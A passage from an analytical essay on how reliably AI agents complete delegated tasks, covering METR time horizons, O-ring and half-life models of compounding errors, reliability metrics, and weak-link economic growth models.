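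Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's two success rates, so his reading of the internal data seems sound. He attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones people meet at work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

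One objection is that ECI wasn't designed to measure time horizons. Horizons double every few months, so a small error in the conversion can become a large one. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark 80% horizon of six to seven hours for OpenAI's models, but METR's latest 50% figure suggests one nearer two and a half to five hours, which would make the ratio about 13 to 25. Naam also cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That looks too high for 80% success, because more than two months later METR found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, though on new and harder tasks.

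Comparing 50% horizons avoids both the index and most of the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the two and a quarter hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. The models may not be the same, but a gap that large would still mislead a manager who relied on the benchmark.

The tasks also differ, which could make either number misleading. METR's human times are for people new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI presumably means a task that takes two hours for someone who already knows the code. If so, the same agent would have a shorter horizon at OpenAI without being less capable. That explains some of the gap, but the shorter horizon is still the relevant one for an employer who could give the work to an experienced member of staff.

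Critics have also pointed out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher can ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong. This is less of a problem for METR, because people have completed most of its tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each band were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be nearly 80 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but less of the gap at 50%. To settle this, OpenAI would have to give people a sample of the same tasks and publish their success rate, h, which is also needed to work out the bar for these tasks.

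Finally, Anthropic may be ahead, but it has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

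According to The Rundown AI, METR was still able to publish that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. That figure measures the speed of progress on benchmarks, so it can't show how often Anthropic's agents succeed at the tasks its staff give them. Success rates for each range of task length, like those in OpenAI's comparison, would be a better answer to Naam than further arguments about the index.

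Naam is right that employers shouldn't read METR's horizons as the length of task they can delegate, and METR's researchers agree. His further claim that the internal horizons are the true measure of AI capability is weaker, because those horizons depend on what staff choose to delegate and how they estimate the time, and both can change from month to month.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids some of these problems by using real freelance projects that somebody has already paid for. A professional has already completed each project, so none is impossible. An agent receives the whole project, and evaluators decide whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. An agent therefore fails if it does most of the work well but one essential part badly.

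When the index was released, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The O-ring formula shows that the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months could have come from a smaller improvement on each part of a project. If every project had twenty equally hard parts that fail independently, the success rate per part would have risen from 83% to about 96%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows why whole-project scores can stay close to zero for a long time and then climb quickly. It also suggests that the next step will be harder. Passing 78% of projects, the lowest bar in the worked example, would require a success rate of 98.8% per part, which means cutting the present failure rate per part by more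 than two-thirds.

A freelance client normally checks the work before paying, so the success rate required for checked work is the better comparison. With a perfect $40 check and retries allowed, the agent in the worked example had to succeed only about 20% of the time to be cheaper than a human under the same conditions. Fable 5.2 would exceed that rate comfortably, and the other two models would barely exceed it. The agent of October 2025 would have needed about forty attempts per accepted project, and someone would have had to review each one. These comparisons assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent probably fails some projects no matter how many times it tries.

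Anthropic's lead on the index seems considerable, but too small to explain Naam's 33-fold gap. On the curve implied by OpenAI's October data, going from 21% to 41% corresponds to handling tasks about four times as long. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the current lead may be smaller.

Employers may still expect more than clients do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the ECI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. One research group's work is a narrow sample, and employees have the advantage of knowing how their colleagues like things done. But many firms would judge an agent the same way, by giving it an employee's task and asking whether they would accept the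 result from that employee.

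## Do an agent's errors compound as the O-ring formula assumes?

The formula p = qⁿ assumes that an agent has the same chance, q, of completing each step and that steps fail independently. If that were true of AI agents, q would be enough to predict an agent's success on a task of any length. METR's results fit the assumption only roughly. This matters because an agent that fails half the time may be failing on particular tasks rather than at random, and a firm could learn to give those tasks to someone else.

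### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated each minute that a task would take a person as one step. In this model an agent is as likely to fail in the first minute as in the hundredth. If q is its chance of getting through one minute, it completes a task of t minutes with probability q^t. Let H be the 50% horizon, so that q^H = 1/2. Then

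p(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

The agent's chance of success halves with each additional H minutes of work, as in radioactive decay, so H is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = H × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times as long, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long, or about one seventieth. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

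If the 99% horizon is one seventieth of the 50% horizon, it must double about six times to reach the 50% horizon's current length. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that this would take about four years. At METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about 22 months.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. This suggested to him that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the same two kinds of curve on a set of maths and programming puzzles. The two curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude.

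### A test on GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes, which under the model implies a failure rate of about 0.5% per minute and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon at the time was only 25 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from how METR fitted the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that made every curve too flat and generally lowered 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's original data and got a slope (β) of 1.11 for GPT-5, which would put its 80% horizon at about 39 minutes if its 50% horizon stayed at 137 minutes. But on METR's enlarged set of tasks, 19 of the 20 models Zhao analysed had a slope of one or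 less. Their 80% horizons are therefore at most a quarter of their 50% horizons, shorter than the half-life model predicts.

For high reliability, the choice of curve matters much more. A logistic curve through GPT-5's two original horizons has β = ln(4)/ln(137/25), or about 0.81, and its 99% horizon is H/99^(1/β), or 29 seconds. Hamilton (2026) tried another standard curve, the Weibull, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

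p(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

The parameter s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1, as in the half-life model, and falls over time when k is below 1.

| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life, from the 50% horizon alone | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic, through both original horizons | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull, through both original horizons | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |
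| Logistic, with Zhao's slope | 39 minutes | 2 minutes 11 seconds |

None of the numbers in the last column is very reliable. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for another seven, and estimated that distinguishing the two curves where failures are rare would take more than 10,000 tasks. Because of these results, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

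The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which adds to the doubt. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the fitted curve became much steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

Research that METR mentions suggests people may get even trivial tasks wrong 0.5% to 1% of the time. An agent that failed trivial tasks more than 1% of the time would have no 99% horizon, because its success rate would not reach 99% at any task length. Broken benchmark tasks would have the same effect.

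### Differences between tasks

GPT-5's failures were partly random and partly tied to particular tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Chance can't explain that much agreement, since six coin flips all come out the same only 3% of the time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so the sample was small. But the pattern also appears in a larger one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If a task's length alone set the chance of success and each run were independent, that figure would have been about 60%.

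The example below shows how this affects retries. In the first column, the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. In the second, it always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest.

| Result | Same chance on every task | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of six attempts succeeds | 98% | 66% |
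| All six attempts succeed | 2% | 34% |

With mixed tasks, retrying soon stops helping, even with a perfect check. But a firm that can recognise the first third of tasks can delegate them without a check, even though the agent's average success rate is only 50%. Recognising them would take more than six trials, because an agent that fails up to 39% of the time still has at least a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

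This also means that the O-ring formula, which multiplies average success rates, is too pessimistic for repetitive work. Suppose a job requires the agent to do ten tasks correctly. If the ten are different tasks drawn at random from the mixture, the agent completes the job with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.1%, as the formula predicts. If the job is one task repeated ten times, the chance is about 33%, because a third of such jobs repeat a task that the agent always gets right.

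Repeated runs of METR's tasks also show reliability falling more slowly than a half-life and independent runs would predict. Zhao cites a study in which the task length at which an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a half-life and independent runs, it would be four times shorter. If the 2.3 ratio held for the best public models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would shrink to about 12 hours when all four attempts had to succeed.

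The term "80% horizon" is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It can mean the length at which an agent would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task of that length picked at random. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, the first definition gives about 110 minutes for what is probably Claude Opus 4.5, and the second gives 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes, and METR replied that its method comes closer to the second definition. A manager who delegates every task that comes up needs the second number, while one who screens out unusually hard tasks can rely on something nearer the first.

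### Why the curve flattens

Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Hamilton and Ord took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Differences between tasks could produce the same curve even if an agent's chance of failing did not fall during any task.

Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for the agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails 41% of one-hour tasks. Of the attempts that get through the first hour of a longer task, 21% fail in the second hour, and of those that get through the second, 11% fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls, even though the rate for each kind of task is constant, because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the remaining attempts each hour.

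Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a slope of one or less could be an average of curves that each have a constant failure rate, and that a failure rate that rises during the task could produce the same curve. So we can't tell from the shape of METR's curve whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from chance within a task. Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate in METR's repeated runs, and for the five best models in the original data, the evidence pointed to a rising one. But on the enlarged set, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The finding of a rising rate also assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task, which Zhao went on to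 test.

The time a task takes a person may also be a poor measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. If the chance of failure were constant per minute, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would succeed on 91% of two-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumes. A 30-minute task may therefore not have many more places to fail than a two-minute one, but a five-hour task probably does.

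### Long tasks can make early steps harder

In Zhao's test, models computed a chain of sums, working out each value from the previous one and numbers from two lists. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, a second small model, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

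Longer lists in the instructions explained most of the effect on the first model, where they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), and about half on the second. So a step's success rate, q, depended on n, whereas the O-ring formula treats the two as independent. If agents on real tasks behave the same way, a firm that measures q on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones. However, these were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and the strongest agents may not have the same trouble at such lengths.

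When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, its error rate fell back to its short-task level. A firm could similarly stop a long job where someone can verify the intermediate result, then start a fresh run from there. The chaining model described earlier leaves out this benefit of checking partway because it assumes that a step's success rate doesn't depend on the chain's length.

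### Errors that cause more errors

Mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The largest models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, which corresponds to an average success rate of about 95% per turn.

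The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They were less accurate than at the start even when the record was fully correct, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy. Larger models were just as prone to repeat the pattern of errors.

Models that reason in text before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, and they also completed many more steps. In a test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors were independent, those last two results would correspond to failure rates of 0.16% and 0.03% per step, and a test of single steps would hardly detect the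 difference. Both of Zhao's models also reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't seem to remove the separate effect of a longer task.

In strict O-ring work, the first mistake ruins the output, so the mistakes that follow from it don't reduce the chance of success further. Later mistakes matter when somebody could still have repaired the first, or when each mistake does separate damage, such as another wrong refund.

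### Agents that repair their mistakes

Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective success rate per step is 1 − 0.01(1 − r). Over 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time with no repair, 61% if it repairs half its mistakes and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Errors still compound, but more slowly. The agents in Rahman and colleagues' tests repaired far fewer than nine in ten, since they never noticed their mistake in over a third of the faulty runs.

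In METR's early data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may have corrected earlier mistakes more often than agents do. However, the human results pool people of different ability, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly with task length, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does.

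Newer models don't seem to have closed this gap by changing the shape of the curve. When METR compared ways of predicting results on held-out tasks, using the same slope for every model worked best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on data that run to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and k. Progress has mostly moved the curve towards longer tasks. A newer model fails less often at any given task length, but its reliability still falls in a similar way as tasks get longer relative to its horizon.

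### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

METR's curves describe average success. Rabanser and colleagues instead turned the four aspects of reliability introduced earlier into scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the main formula for each.

| Aspect | Main formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² | p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Success rate after a change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 | The change can be new wording, a new data format or a tool failure |
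| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)² | c is the agent's stated confidence; y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity) | Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a serious one |

The full consistency score also measures whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. The researchers average the first three aspects into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

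The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 general tasks involving web pages and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

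Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, and recent models broke fewer rules, but agents remained inconsistent from one run to the next. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

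The consistency score is a poor guide to success in O-ring work because an agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks, always fails on another 40%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. A second agent always succeeds on 75%, always fails on 5%, and succeeds half the time on 20%. Both score 0.8 for consistency. If each task is attempted five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 41% of tasks and the second on 76%.

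Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, does distinguish them. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting it, and it would better test whether agents are becoming fit for weak-link work. Rabanser and colleagues' finding is still bad news for a firm that wants the same request to produce the same result each time, such as one deciding on refunds.

### Delegating to an agent that knows when it will fail

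Predictability could make an agent useful well below the reliability bar. Take the worked example with a loss of $20,000, where an unchecked agent had to succeed 96.1% of the time. Suppose an agent would succeed on only 80% of tasks, but is confident about 70% of them and gets 99% of those right. After attempting the other 30%, it hands them to the human. The average worth per task is then

0.7 × $780 + 0.3 × $160 = $594

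The $780 is what the confident results are worth after losses and the agent's $10 cost. The $160 is the human's usual $170 less that $10. Using only the human would earn $170 per task, and using only the agent would lose $3,210. If the tasks the agent hands back are also too hard for the human, the firm can leave them undone and still earn $543. The reliability bar is almost the same as before, but it now applies only to the tasks the agent keeps.

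This requires an agent whose stated confidence helps distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't use its reports to judge which tasks are more likely to have failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

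The standard is demanding when mistakes are expensive. If the 80% agent hands back 10% of its correct results, it must hand back at least 85% of its wrong ones for delegation to beat the human. Newer models are generally better at telling their correct results from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest are worse than their predecessors. A firm is therefore more likely to be able to rely on an agent's confidence for structured work with clear rules than for open-ended research, and should first measure how well that confidence predicts correct results on its own tasks.

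Rabanser and colleagues asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished. Checking confidence at that point can keep a wrong report from reaching a client, but it is too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent. For actions like payments, either the firm has to choose the tasks beforehand, using records of which kinds the agent gets right every time, or the agent has to stop before it acts. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the task to a person. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks would mark that handoff as a failure, so the agent with the higher score may not be the safer one to delegate to.

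## Do weak links hold back the economy-wide gains from agents?

If agents take over most of the steps in a job, the steps left to people limit how much the firm gains, and the same could happen to a whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) combines all the economy's tasks with the kind of adjustable average that Jones used in 2011 for the inputs firms buy, and sets the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), at 0.3. In the earlier example, where one of ten steps is done at a tenth of full strength, that value would reduce output to 26% of its maximum.

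In the model, either people or machines (including software and AI) can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so the tasks they do become cheap, and firms spend a growing share of their money on the tasks that still need people. Suppose each kind of task accounts for half of costs, and machines become ten times as productive. At σ = 0.3, the machine tasks fall to about 17% of costs. If machines become a hundred times as productive, the share falls to 4%. Improving them further does little unless they also take over more tasks.

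The choice of 0.3 for σ has some support. Estimates of how readily firms substitute capital for labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines, so σ should be lower. The history of computers is also consistent with a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

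### Automation and past growth

Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers and machines don't account for:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers all growth except what comes from machines improving faster than people, so it includes people getting better at their tasks. In American private business since 1950, productivity has grown 1.2% a year. The baseline was at most −0.1% a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital earning 35% of income, that difference accounts for essentially all of the growth.

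They then find that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Better machines would have made the tasks they already did so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have had little effect on productivity.

These figures depend heavily on how quickly automation spread. The researchers estimated this by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and say when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation spread only half as fast, the minimum lead for machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Even at ChatGPT's rate, the lost growth is 57% if σ is 0.1. It seems safe to conclude that automation mattered a great deal, but the 87% is a rough estimate.

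### Unlimited free software

The simplest way to see how weak links limit growth is to make one product unlimited and free. Software is about 2% of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces. Let s be that share and x the amount of software as a multiple of today's. At σ = 1/2, the adjustable average becomes a harmonic mean, and output Y, also as a multiple of today's, satisfies

1/Y = s/x + (1 − s)

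When x is 1, Y is 1. As x grows without limit, the software term disappears and Y rises to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Ten times as much software already brings 1.8%. For any σ below one, the gain from an unlimited supply is

new GDP / old GDP = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

At Jones and Tonetti's own σ of 0.3, the economy becomes only 0.9% richer.

The calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, including its workers and machines. If the people and equipment that produce software moved to other work and did it equally well, the gain at σ = 1/2 would be about 4%. The calculation also leaves out any new inventions or investment that the software makes possible.

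A more serious limitation for agents is that the 2% covers only what software does now. An agent that does an accountant's work replaces part of the accountant's wages, which are not in that 2%. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and the same formula gives a gain of about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from the published version of Jones's essay on AI and the economic future, but in that version cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share at σ = 0.2, so the two figures match only because a larger share offsets a lower elasticity.

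### Growth when automation feeds itself

Automation can also speed up research, which then improves machines and leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop both with machines improving at their historical pace and with machines throughout the economy improving as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones presented newer results in May.

| | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
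|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people, March paper | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start, March paper | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth, March paper | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Later growth, May slides | 2.6% | 13% |

In the March paper, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher at the historical pace than if growth had stayed constant. At the faster pace, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't be infinite, so this result shows only that the model stops being a useful guide before then.

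If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. At the historical pace, this requirement makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, so forecasting this century doesn't require knowing whether some tasks will always need people.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly ideas lead to further ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this Φ (phi), and growth explodes if it exceeds one. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, a rough formula is

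Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's yearly improvement, and 3% is initial growth in total output. An x of 1.7%, the historical rate, gives a Φ of about 1, and 4%, the rate in the computer industry, gives about 2. By this formula, an explosion needs an x of about 1.75%, barely above the historical rate. That increase would hardly matter this century because growth accelerates very slowly when Φ is near 1, but doubling the rate would change the forecast greatly.

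### Objections to the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is reasonable for past growth but unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same rule, whereas companies would presumably aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its parameters come from decades when AI did little research. Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a digital workforce that grows with investment.

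Companies have always had reason to aim research at bottlenecks, because those tasks cost them the most. The historical rate of automation already includes the results of that effort, so this objection works only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove. The objection about self-improvement is stronger. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI research can't automate its own work first and then advance faster.

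Jones accepts much of this. In slides from the Hoover Institution (2025), he notes that continued automation may not raise growth by itself, but AI could raise it by increasing the share of remaining tasks automated each year. If machines did all research tasks, growth could explode.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disputes both the historical rate and the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of work. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a dementia patient through a confused night, for several decades. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of those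 jobs that growth requires.

The paper already defends the fixed list of tasks. If every task is essential, adding a new one adds another weak link and could reduce output, so Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a more complicated version in which new products require new tasks, and found that many of the predictions stayed the same.

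The rate of automation matters more to the forecast than the fixed list does. The blogger expects that putting the faster rate into the model would produce the faster forecast. A low σ holds growth back only while some essential tasks still need people. Unlimited productivity at 95% of tasks raises output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 1/2. Once machines do every task, people's slow improvement no longer limits growth at either value.

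σ is also uncertain for changes this large. Suppose remote work is a third of the economy and the remote workforce grows a thousandfold. Output rises by about half if the elasticity between remote and other work is 0.5, but about 300-fold if it is 10. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that the present economy-wide elasticity isn't enough to show whether a bottleneck exists.

The historical pace looks too slow for computer work, where agents have improved enormously since the data end. The forecast for robots looks too confident because it relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks. The blogger asserts without argument that the trend carries over to physical work, but even among computer tasks, horizons are far shorter for those that depend on vision.

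### Two reasons people still do a task

People may keep a task because an agent can't do it, or because an agent does it too unreliably to work alone. An agent can't rewire a house. It may well be able to prepare a tax return, but a mistake could be expensive enough that a person has to check every return. The growth model doesn't separate these cases because it only compares the cost of using a machine with the cost of using a person.

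Making an agent more consistent doesn't help with a task it always fails. The agent needs a new ability, such as using a robot's hands, and until it has one, the task makes up a growing share of the total cost as the other tasks get cheaper. For a task the agent sometimes gets right, greater reliability first reduces retries and later makes checking its work unnecessary.

Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the check is perfect and the agent retries until it succeeds, each correct result takes an average of 20 minutes of human time at 50% reliability, 11.1 minutes at 90% and 10.1 at 99%. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% therefore saves about one minute, unless the firm can then stop checking, which saves about ten more. A person who has to check everything can produce at most six times as much as before, however many agents are available.

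The next table applies that sixfold limit to all cognitive work. It uses Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, holds the amount of capital fixed, and assumes that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of GDP. These are illustrative calculations, not results from their paper.

| Gain in GDP | Nobody changes to another kind of work | Cognitive workers can move to other work |
|---|---|---|
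| People check everything, so cognitive workers produce six times as much | 18.6% | 36% |
| Agents work unchecked, without limit | 19.0% | 48% |

The harder it is for people to move into work that agents can't do, the less the economy gains from making agents reliable enough to work unchecked. If nobody can change jobs, having to check agents' work barely reduces the economy's gain from them, because physical work limits output anyway. If office workers can become equally good nurses and electricians, checking keeps some of them in office work and reduces the gain by a quarter.

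The two bottlenecks may also last different lengths of time. If the earlier estimate of about 16 months to go from 80% to 96% success holds across office work, unreliability would delay automation by a few years at most, so a delay of several decades would have to come from tasks that agents can't do at all.

The history of driverless cars is a reason to doubt that the delay will be so short. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its 2005 driverless car race. Cars could finish a desert course then, but companies needed much longer to make them dependable in traffic. AI now improves much faster, and testing an agent on old invoices is easier than testing a car on rare accidents. Still, the last few percentage points of reliability may take longer than the trend suggests.

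### Harm can come sooner

Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve before output rises much. Jones argues that they may make the harms come sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to cause harm. In Jones's example, a system better than any human at software engineering would bring modest economic gains by itself, but someone could misuse it to break into the financial system or a virology lab.

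The formula for free software shows the same asymmetry. Here is how GDP responds when only the supply of software changes.

| Software available, compared with now | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Half | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| One tenth | −15% | −51% |

The bottom row is an extreme case, and nobody has measured the elasticity of an economy that has lost nine tenths of its software. Over time, firms would find ways around the loss, as Jones's earlier work on poor countries found they often do. But in the first days after an attack they would have few substitutes, so the short-run loss could be worse than the long-run elasticity suggests.

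Attackers can also use much less reliable agents. An attacker with many possible targets needs to get into only one (the best-shot rule), while a defender has to protect nearly every important link. An agent that succeeds against 1% of targets has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. An attacker could use such an agent if failed attempts took few resources and went unnoticed, but an accountant couldn't use one that fails 99% of the time. Current agents could therefore be dangerous in areas where they are still far too unreliable to do useful work alone.

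Backups reduce this asymmetry because an attacker then has to damage several links at once. Defenders can also use agents to find flaws, but fixing most of the flaws may not be enough. Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending a third of one percent of GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety. Jones also wants the country to use the years before the large economic gains arrive to prepare.

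## Who pays when a delegated step fails?

The reliability bar counts the full loss from a wrong output, whoever suffers it. A firm deciding whether to delegate is likely to count only what it expects to pay itself. In the worked example, a $20,000 loss gives a bar of 96.1%. If the firm bears only a tenth of that loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest, it acts as if the bar were

0.97 − 190/(1,000 + 2,000) = 0.907

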